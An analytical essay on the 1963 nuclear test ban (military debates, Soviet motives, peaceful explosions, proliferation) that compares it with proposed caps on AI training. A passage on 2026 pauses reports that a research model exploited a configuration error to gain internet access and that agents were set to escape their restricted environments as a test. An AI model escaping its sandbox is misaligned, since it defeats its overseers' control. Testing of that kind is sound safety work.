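The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) records eleven days of hearings held jointly with two other committees between 12 and 27 August. McNamara, the treaty's main defender on military questions, argued that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. It had more than twice as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and many more intercontinental missiles. Its warheads below a few megatons also had more yield for their weight than Soviet ones, which had let it put large numbers of missiles in silos and submarines.

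He conceded that the Soviet Union led in weapons of tens of megatons. It had tested a 60-megaton device that its designers could probably develop into a 100-megaton weapon. But he thought several smaller bombs would do more damage than one huge one, and that the huge missile needed to carry it would be hard to protect. The United States could also build a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without another test, and with underground tests it could develop a 35-megaton warhead for its Titan II missile.

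*Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), from the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, quotes McNamara's central claim that the ban would "retard Soviet progress and thereby prolong the duration of our technological superiority". On this view, the ban would set the United States back slightly but strengthen its position relative to the Soviet Union.

McNamara was arguing for the treaty, but the secret advice was less reassuring. The CIA's director thought that years of unlimited underground testing would let the Soviet Union overcome the American lead in light thermonuclear warheads and small tactical weapons. Soviet designers could extrapolate from underground tests of perhaps 200 kilotons to one-megaton warheads, as American designers had done for Minuteman. Eventually both countries would approach "the same physics limits".

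The Joint Chiefs of Staff reached a similar view in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They concluded that if both sides kept the treaty, the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead at high yields, while the Soviet Union could probably erase the American lead at low yields. Catching up would cost a great deal, however, and the Soviet economy was already under strain. McNamara's claim could still be right if the Soviet Union progressed more slowly by testing underground than in the open, but the treaty would then only delay the Soviet Union from catching up.

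The Chiefs had set four conditions for accepting a partial ban:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any important field that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw easily.
- If the treaty fell short on Soviet leads or on cheating, it must bring enough advantages elsewhere to make up for it.

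The Joint Chiefs of Staff said the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty fell short of their military standards because the Soviet Union led in high-yield weapons. They supported it because they expected political benefits, such as lower tension and fewer new nuclear states, to outweigh the military loss. They also asked for four safeguards: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better detection of Soviet tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes their support as conditional on these safeguards.

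Underground testing mattered most. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that a comprehensive ban would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate inspections. Once Khrushchev offered to leave underground tests out of the ban, they no longer saw a need for inspections, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing and more money for the laboratories in exchange for military support.

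Even so, that support was grudging. The Air Force chief, General Curtis LeMay, said he would probably have advised against the treaty if Kennedy had not already signed it, according to Papers Past's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. The other three Chiefs said they would probably have supported it anyway. Time reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, told senators the treaty was not in the national interest.

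### Teller's objection

Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, believed a test ban could put the United States at an enormous disadvantage to the Soviet Union. He thought there was a good chance that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had produced a "decisive lead". Teller said Khrushchev had refused to sign a ban in 1960, but now had the knowledge he wanted and could use a ban to stop the United States from getting it.

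Teller's main concern was defence against ballistic missiles. He argued that it could upset the strategic balance, that the Soviet Union was ahead in developing it, and that the United States needed atmospheric tests to catch up. He imagined the Soviets building a defence, leaving the treaty in a day and setting off 100 to 500 explosions in the following week to check that it worked. The United States would need about three months to begin useful tests.

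The Chiefs agreed that the Soviet Union seemed to be further along in missile defence, but they did not agree that the treaty would make much difference. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, explained that most of the difficulty lay in spotting incoming missiles early, telling warheads from decoys and tracking many objects at once, which had little to do with nuclear tests. His predecessor, Herbert York, expected attackers to stay well ahead of any defence. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon took three to eight years to develop, so a few months' delay in testing would not be decisive, even if the Soviet Union suddenly carried out a burst of tests.

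Teller had a better point about blackout, in which a defensive nuclear explosion blinds the defender's own radar. Only tests in the atmosphere could reproduce it fully. McNamara answered that engineers would "design around the remaining uncertainties". The CIA briefing suggests that both sides faced these uncertainties. The United States had carried out ten tests above 100,000 feet and the Soviet Union six, but neither had all the data it wanted.

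A Senate subcommittee led by John Stennis, who opposed the treaty, found that it had serious and perhaps "formidable" military disadvantages. The Senate still approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

### What Moscow had to lose

More than 60 per cent of Soviet tests before the treaty took place in 1961 and 1962. Those tests gave Moscow its lead at the highest yields, though the CIA believed that no Soviet missile could yet carry a 100-megaton warhead between continents. At 2 to 10 megatons, the Soviet Union and the United States were about equal. The CIA had never detected a Soviet thermonuclear device lighter than 600 pounds.

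The option to test underground was at first worth less to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 496 Soviet underground tests in total. The Arms Control Association's figures show 494 Soviet tests after 1962, which implies that only two of the first 221 were underground. The Soviet Union held no tests in 1963 and nine in 1964, when the United States held 45. Still, when China attacked the treaty, the Soviet government replied that it could test underground and enlarge its stockpile if it needed to.

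The Chiefs asked, "Why do the Russians want this treaty now?" in a list of questions attached to Taylor (1963), *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*. The United States and Britain had offered a partial ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Goodby, who drafted the text with his colleague Thomas Pickering, told the American oral-history project ADST that the Soviets accepted it a year later with very minor changes.

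One difference was that in August 1962 the Soviet Union was in the middle of a test series, and by July 1963 it had the results. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, put this first among the likely Soviet reasons for accepting a ban. He told the Senate that the tests had persuaded Soviet scientists they had reached rough technical parity in many critical areas, though he admitted this was speculation. His other reasons, in the transcript held as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), included the shock of the Cuban crisis, the quarrel with China and the wish to spend more on consumer goods. Eisenhower had also chosen a convenient moment in 1958, when he offered to suspend testing as an American series was ending.

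Others have seen Khrushchev's decision as a sign more of weakness than of confidence. An essay in The New York Review of Books treats it as a retreat, since Moscow had insisted for five years on banning all tests or none, and attributes it to the same pressure that had led him to put missiles in Cuba. Goodby thought the missile crisis itself mattered, as did Kennedy's public pledge in June not to test first in the atmosphere, which may have reassured Khrushchev that Kennedy could speak for the American government.

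These explanations can all be partly true, but they are mostly inferences by Americans. Moscow changed its position after both the test series and the crisis, so timing alone cannot distinguish their effects.

### The argument that the ban was cheap

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Both governments could keep testing underground.
2. Underground tests would answer most of the questions that still mattered to them.
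3. Each thought its position acceptable, and neither expected the other to gain a decisive lead under the ban.
4. The ban therefore cost each of them little, so modest benefits were enough to make it worthwhile.

The American records support this well, except for very high yields and the effects of explosions in the air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, add that pressure on both sides to continue testing shaped the treaty. The claim about Soviet confidence is the least certain part because the evidence here is indirect.

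The two governments had invested in different weapons, and each could value its own lead more than the other's, so the argument does not require both to believe they were ahead overall. American officials had repeatedly decided in the 1950s not to develop very large bombs, so by their own standards they lost little by giving up the chance to test them.

### Was a cheap limit worth having?

The ban probably did not restrain the United States or the Soviet Union much, because both could keep testing. Based on the totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States averaged about 17 tests a year from 1945 to 1962 and about 24 a year from 1964 to 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 16 to 18. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty did not impede weapons development in either country.

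Several witnesses at the hearings warned that the safeguards might speed up the arms race. The administration said it would expand underground testing beyond its existing plans for 1964. The physicist Leo Szilard argued that a vigorous underground programme would not further peace, according to the CIA's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*.

Supporters replied that a first agreement had political value even if its direct effects were small. Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step". *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that people who want disarmament often accept modest limits as part of a longer programme, while those who want stability tend to see partial measures as missed opportunities. FAS hoped the treaty would lead to bans on nuclear weapons in space, which followed in 1967, and on underground tests, which took until 1996. It is hard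 to know whether the space ban would have happened without the test ban.

The objection would be stronger if a stricter treaty had been available in 1963. The Joint Chiefs had opposed a comprehensive ban in June. Goodby doubted that the Senate would ratify a comprehensive ban with only three inspections a year, and on 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would not accept even one inspection.

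## The commercial value of training AI models

The 1963 treaty kept weapons designers from learning some of what they wanted to know, but it did not stop any company from selling a product. Governments paid for nuclear tests and had nothing to sell afterwards. A large AI training run, by contrast, produces a model that a private company can start selling within months. A training cap would therefore cut the income of developers, their investors and their suppliers, all of whom can lobby against it.

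### Digging canals with nuclear explosives

Nuclear explosions once had commercial backers too. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for them. The most ambitious proposal, which was never carried out, was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes six cratering experiments in Nevada between 1962 and 1968, the largest with a yield of 104 kilotons. These explosions threw radioactive debris into the air, so designers developed devices that got very little of their energy from fission. The excavation work ended in the early 1970s as public concern about contamination grew.

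Industry was more interested in natural gas. Between 1967 and 1973 companies and the government carried out three projects that used nuclear explosions to crack dense rock and release the gas inside. The wells produced much more than conventional ones nearby, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Although the projected doses were below 1 per cent of natural background radiation, few Americans wanted radioactive gas. To be profitable, the business would also have needed hundreds of nuclear-stimulated wells over several decades. The United States closed Plowshare in 1977 without putting any of the explosions to industrial use.

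The Soviet programme was much larger, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. More than half either created storage cavities in underground salt or sent seismic waves through the earth's crust to map it. Another 17 per cent, or about 21, were attempts to increase oil and gas production, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (2000), a later edition of Nordyke's review. An earlier edition, *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, states that the mapping and the oil work "appear to have had a positive cost benefit". This assessment comes from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory that had worked on Plowshare, but it suggests that the Soviet explosions had some value.

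Even this modest business complicated a test ban, because a device that could dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon. In September 1958 the Soviet delegate Vasily Emelyanov called Plowshare a "cover" for continued weapons tests, though the Soviet Union began its own programme a few years later. Plowshare paid for 16 tests just to develop new devices. The salt cavities were a further problem because one made to store gas could also muffle a secret weapons test.

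The 1976 treaty gave peaceful explosions the same 150-kiloton limit as weapons tests. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, also from Livermore, sets out the American position that a comprehensive treaty would have to prohibit both, since any peaceful explosion could further weapons research. China held out for an exemption for peaceful explosions until the last months of the negotiations in 1996. Governments could give up these explosions fairly easily because hardly anyone was making money from them.

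### What one developer earns and owes

AI developers have large revenues. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to American regulators on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders rely mainly on press reports for its revenue.

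| Anthropic | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press reports |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Company filing |
| Future computing contracts | $417 billion to $807 billion | Press tallies of contracts in the filing |
| Market value, October 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Unnamed investors, cited by Reuters |

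The third-quarter figure is probably about right. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic privately told shareholders its revenue had grown by about 45 per cent from $11.6 billion in the second quarter. The range for contracts is wide because the total depends on which deals are counted. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the higher total, which includes deals that Anthropic can cancel.

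### Old models and new ones

A training cap would not stop Anthropic from selling the models it already has, but more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A cap would probably cost the company less than that share of its revenue, because customers move to the newest model when there is one, and most would presumably keep paying for the one they had if no newer model appeared. Some of the recent models may also be older ones with extra training, which a cap might still allow.

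The cost of a cap is the difference between what the company would earn with new models and without them. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a cap this rate would double in a year, to about $93 billion. The loss from a cap would then depend on sales of existing models.

| Sales of existing models after a year | Annual revenue under a cap | Loss compared with no cap |
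|---|---|---|
| Rise by half as more businesses adopt them | $70 billion | $23 billion |
| Stay level | $46 billion | $46 billion |
| Halve as rivals cut prices | $23 billion | $70 billion |

The last row is plausible because prices have been falling fast. Yeni Şafak cites data from Morningstar, an investment research firm, showing a 97 per cent drop in the price of AI text processing since the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that free, openly available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. If better models stopped appearing but rivals could still train models as good as the existing ones, Anthropic would soon have little to offer that others did not. But lower prices could attract enough extra use to keep total spending up.

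A training cap would reduce a developer's profit by less than its revenue, because the developer would also spend less on training. Lost revenue understates the loss to customers, who would go without models that might have been worth more to them than the price.

Anthropic's contracts could make the cost of a cap on training more urgent, because customers pay according to how much they use its models while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. The $417 billion in commitments equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Under a cap, it could use the chips to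 serve customers instead of training models, but only if enough customers wanted the existing models.

Investors have also paid for expected growth. A value of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, before it disclosed some of its results to them. Technology shares were falling generally, so slower growth may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop of half a trillion dollars is larger than any loss in the table, which suggests that shareholders might resist a cap even if the company could tolerate it.

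### One building for permitted and restricted work

Few industries depended on peaceful nuclear explosives, which were hard to distinguish from weapons. Data centres are just as hard to classify from outside, but the economy depends on them far more. Khaleej Times reports that more than half of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's models in the year to September 2026.

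Governments therefore cannot copy the nuclear solution of banning the civilian activity along with the dangerous one. A training cap avoids some of the cost because it does not restrict inference, so those companies could keep their existing service. But inspectors would have to check computers that also hold customers' work.

Commerce makes some of the hardware easier to trace, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose its large contracts. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for access to Nvidia chips, according to its filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A foreign government could use this figure to estimate how much computing power the company rents, but not how much of it goes into training.

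### The pauses of 2026

Restraint is possible even when a technology is worth a lot of money. Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. In AI, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training in 2026.

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research that could run code or reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

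In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

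Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to delay training. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

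The cost of these decisions is hard to estimate from outside. OpenAI said that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that figure excludes the cost of the pause. Sales do not seem to have suffered. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold between early August and late October, which includes the September pause. Customers were using models that OpenAI had already trained, so a short pause would not have affected them yet.

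That delay is one reason the pauses are weak evidence about a treaty. Together they lasted about 25 days. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about 145 days, so even a complete 25-day halt would have delayed it by only about a sixth of its length. A treaty might last for years, long enough for the loss of new models to reduce sales.

OpenAI also chose what to stop and when to start again, and said that the August pause "did not halt all research". It had its own reasons to pause, since agents that break out of a test can expose the company to lawsuits and damage its systems. It did not have to trust a rival or admit foreign inspectors. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but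 the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable training for a few weeks without an obvious commercial disaster. They are little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that it could not lift on its own.

### A rule that binds rivals

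Companies might accept a common limit more readily than a unilateral one. Suppose that two firms each earn $10 billion a year from existing models, and that a larger training run costs $6 billion. If only one firm pays for the run, it takes $8 billion of sales from the other. New models also bring in $4 billion of new sales, which the firms share if they both train. Each firm's earnings after paying for training are then:

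- if neither trains, $10 billion
- if both train, 10 + 2 − 6 = $6 billion
- if only one trains, 10 + 8 + 4 − 6 = $16 billion for that firm and 10 − 8 = $2 billion for the other

Each firm earns more by training, whatever the other does, yet if a rule stopped both from training, each would earn $4 billion more than if both trained. If new models created $20 billion of new sales instead of $4 billion, two firms that both trained would earn 10 + 10 − 6 = $14 billion each, and neither would want the rule. In this example, the firms benefit from a common limit only if new sales are below $12 billion.

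Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, which looks more like the second case. If growth keeps slowing and developers mostly take customers from one another, their position will become more like the first.

Some of Anthropic's statements fit this reasoning. In June it wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow" AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In its prospectus, it warns that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

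However, a company gives up little by supporting a rule that does not yet exist, and a market leader may also like a rule that holds back newcomers. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A cap on AI training could obstruct that plan.

The rule would also have to cover foreign rivals. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. An American law would bind OpenAI and Google but leave Moonshot free to train larger models, so Anthropic could sincerely favour an international cap and still oppose a national one.

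## How a test ban was meant to slow new nuclear states

The 1963 test ban bound only the countries that joined it, much as a national cap on AI training would leave foreign companies free to continue. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China was building one. American officials hoped the treaty would restrain both countries, especially China.

### Restraint and collusion

In ordinary mutual restraint, each of two rivals gives something up because the other does. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers worked this way and did not depend on what any third country did. Rivals collude when they work together to keep a third country from getting something, often something they already have. Collusion can fail even if both rivals keep every promise to each other, because its purpose is to change what the third country does.

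Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, apply this idea to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most of the world's countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some countries into complying, and could manage this only because most others complied voluntarily. In their account, the superpowers began to collude after early proliferation had disrupted their own alliances, with France challenging American leadership of NATO and China quarrelling with the Soviet Union.

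Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, give two reasons from this theory for acting together: to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited. As an invented example, suppose that forcing a country to abandon its bomb imposes a burden of 8 and brings each superpower a benefit of 5. A superpower acting alone would lose 3, but each would gain 1 if they split the burden. Exploitation is a risk because the target countries are often allies of a superpower. If Washington had forced West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons while Moscow did nothing about China, only Washington would have damaged an alliance.

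### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Kennedy strongly supported a test ban in his 1960 campaign, and the JFK Library says he believed it would prevent other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons. By 1963 his main concern was China. On 22 January he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the talks was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". He said a treaty would not mean much without China, but he thought the Soviet Union also wanted to use one to put pressure on Beijing. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs this meeting and much of what followed from declassified records.

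The next day Averell Harriman, the diplomat who would later negotiate the treaty, suggested to Kennedy a trade with Moscow. Moscow feared a nuclear-armed Germany as much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China, so the two governments could reach an understanding on both. He wrote that together they could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China sign a test ban. In April, the Chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda to a naval blockade, sabotage, air attacks on nuclear plants and even the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in his covering note, General LeMay called open military force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then break its word. He thought Soviet cooperation would make force more effective, but the Chiefs doubted Moscow would cooperate.

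Civilian officials kept trying. In May, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, who declined to discuss it. At a White House meeting on 21 June, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency head William Foster said that with Soviet help the Chinese "could be handled", even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) quotes the remark from the diary of the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose official published version had left it out.

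How seriously Kennedy took such ideas is disputed. Bundy wrote in 1988 that they had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Pentagon did go beyond talk, although its contingency planning does not show a decision to attack. On 31 July 1963, days after the negotiators had agreed on the treaty, a senior Pentagon official ordered a plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs finished it in December. According to Burr and Richelson, the plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

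### Harriman in Moscow

Soon after Harriman landed in Moscow on 14 July, he received instructions from Kennedy to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development", and whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action.

Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* how Khrushchev deflected his question about the People's Republic of China at their first meeting. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He preferred to talk about France, an American ally that was already testing. He agreed to leave France out of the treaty's text but reserved the right to reconsider if France did not join.

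Later in the month Khrushchev told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", since countries without them shouted the loudest. He may not have believed this. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China's nuclear programme in 1959, and a Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow. But Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not risk discussing action against another communist country, or isolating China while France was also refusing to join the test ban.

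Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China through diplomacy, a theory he set out on 18 July in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*. A senior editor at the Soviet newspaper Pravda had told him that "all 130 countries" should join the treaty, after which poorer countries, especially in Africa, would press China to follow. Beijing was competing with Moscow for those countries' support and would lose some of it by refusing. Harriman called the theory "still too nebulous" to affect his tactics.

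These two views of Khrushchev are compatible. He could refuse to join the United States in threatening China and still use an open treaty to embarrass the Chinese government.

Getting every country to join was awkward because Washington and Moscow did not recognise all the same governments. The United States recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, while the Soviet Union refused to accept that it existed. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not put anything in writing that implied he accepted Taiwan's signature. The two men privately agreed that each government could refuse papers from a regime it did not recognise, and that neither would publicly challenge the other for accepting them. Harriman added that the United States would not object if Communist China joined.

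The two governments therefore worked together to recruit members but agreed on no joint action against a country that stayed out. Harriman had also hoped for a separate agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. He told Khrushchev that such an agreement was not a condition for the test ban, and within three days he had decided to play it down because he expected the Soviet side to respond by bringing up American nuclear weapons in Europe.

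Many scholars think Washington also wanted the treaty to deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing. Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy was more interested in exploiting the split than in making it worse. Either way, dividing the two communist powers would have been useful even if it did nothing to slow China's bomb.

### The West German question

Washington's obvious offer in return was a concession on West Germany. The United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control, partly to give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. When Bundy raised China in May, the Soviet ambassador replied that this force made it no easier for Moscow to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions. In June Kennedy suggested giving up the force as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected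 that the allies were too deeply involved.

In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that German power, and above all the prospect of a German bomb, was the central problem of the Cold War in Europe. On his account, the two sides had reached a largely unspoken settlement by 1963. West Germany would remain non-nuclear and rely on American troops, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban mattered because West Germany was expected to join it, which would make it harder for the country to build a nuclear force of its own.

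The 1963 records support part of this. Harriman paired Germany with China in his January letter. When American officials raised proliferation, Soviet diplomats more than once responded by objecting to the multilateral force. West Germany signed the treaty that August. It had promised its Western allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the test ban was also a commitment to Moscow.

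However, Gromyko was still complaining about the multilateral force that autumn. He would have had less reason to complain if the treaty had settled Germany's nuclear status. At the July meeting Khrushchev had said that the German problem would remain a source of tension until there was a German peace treaty. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose review Maddux and Macdonald include, also thinks Soviet concern about West Germany deserves more weight than Coe and Vaynman give it. But he attributes the eventual settlement to strategic parity, in which each superpower could devastate the other. The Soviet Union did not reach parity until the end of the 1960s, so on his reasoning the 1963 treaty could only have been an early step.

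### The reasoning, premise by premise

The case for a test ban as a barrier to newcomers needs three premises:

1. A new nuclear state needs the kinds of test that the treaty bans.
2. Such a state would join the treaty, or others could press it into complying.
3. Both superpowers would gain enough from stopping it to make the effort.

Harriman told Khrushchev that the United States believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. This premise was too strong, since crude uranium bombs need no test at all and France had already exploded several devices underground in the Algerian desert. A comprehensive ban would have covered underground tests, and Harriman's *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* still describes it as the preferred goal. Once Khrushchev refused all inspections, the negotiators settled for a treaty that let newcomers test underground, as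 their own countries could.

The second premise held for most of the world, since more than 100 countries had signed the treaty by the end of 1963. But few of them were close to building a bomb, and France and China refused to sign. China objected that the treaty would help the nuclear powers "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

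Washington tried to win France over with a letter to President Charles de Gaulle that hinted at American help with nuclear weapons, but de Gaulle still refused to sign the test ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that Kennedy chose to keep the hint vague. Helping France build weapons might have reduced its need for atmospheric tests, but it would have conflicted with the goal of stopping proliferation.

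At the same meeting, Kennedy and his advisers decided that the United States would not withdraw if China merely refused to sign, but would reconsider if China was about to test. In June Kennedy had gone further, telling Macmillan that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, did not leave the treaty or resume atmospheric tests. This suggests that restraining the Soviet Union was reason enough to keep the treaty.

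American officials disagreed about the third premise. Kennedy expected China to be the main American adversary from the late 1960s on, and one adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade. But in a long 1963 study that Kennedy probably never saw, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. He reasoned that Beijing would have strong reasons to stay cautious because it could not strike back if the United States attacked.

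The Soviet gain is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from what Khrushchev told Americans. He said in July that there had already been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue them. If he meant it, Moscow could accept a ban without giving up much, whether or not the ban slowed other countries.

### The states that came later

The history of later nuclear states is a rough check on whether the treaty worked as a barrier.

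| Country | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests after August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Never joined | Underground, and in the atmosphere from 1966 to 1974 |
| China | Never joined | From 1964, in the atmosphere until 1980 |
| India | Signed in 1963 | Underground in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1963, ratified in 1988 | Underground in 1998 |
| Israel | Signed in 1963 | None confirmed |
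| South Africa | Joined in 1963 | None confirmed |
| North Korea | Never joined | Underground from 2006 to 2017 |

India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all built nuclear weapons after accepting the treaty. None is known to have broken it, though Israel or South Africa would have done so if either caused the flash of 1979. The treaty seems to have influenced where countries tested more than whether they built a bomb.

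The test ban may still have slowed some new nuclear states. A device tested underground can become a weapon, but a first test underground requires a deep shaft or tunnel and instruments that can survive close to the explosion. Because so many states had signed the ban, a test in the open air was also more politically damaging than it had been in 1960. India tested underground in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful, which suggests that its government cared how the test looked.

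The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today also does not settle whether the test ban slowed their spread. Coe and Vaynman find that the nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but they credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpowers' enforcement of it. American security guarantees also gave several allies less reason to build their own bombs. Isolating the test ban's effect would require evidence from inside a government that considered building a bomb and gave up the idea. Sweden, for example, studied nuclear weapons for years, signed the test ban in 1963 and abandoned the idea of building them later that decade. The American records show why Kennedy wanted a ban, but not whether it changed any Swedish decision.

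## The charge that test bans were discriminatory

American officials wanted a test ban to hold back new nuclear states, and some of the countries it might have held back called it unfair. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty, and India refused to sign the comprehensive ban in 1996. All three complained that the leading powers would keep their weapons while asking others to stop testing.

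### Unequal rules and unequal effects

A treaty can treat countries unequally in its wording or in its effects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does so in its wording. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

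A test ban forbids every country the same explosions, but a country that has already carried out 300 tests gives up less than one that has carried out none. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the rules themselves are unequal. If Japan and China swapped places in that treaty, Japan could keep nuclear weapons and China could not, whereas swapping places in a test ban would not change either country's obligations.

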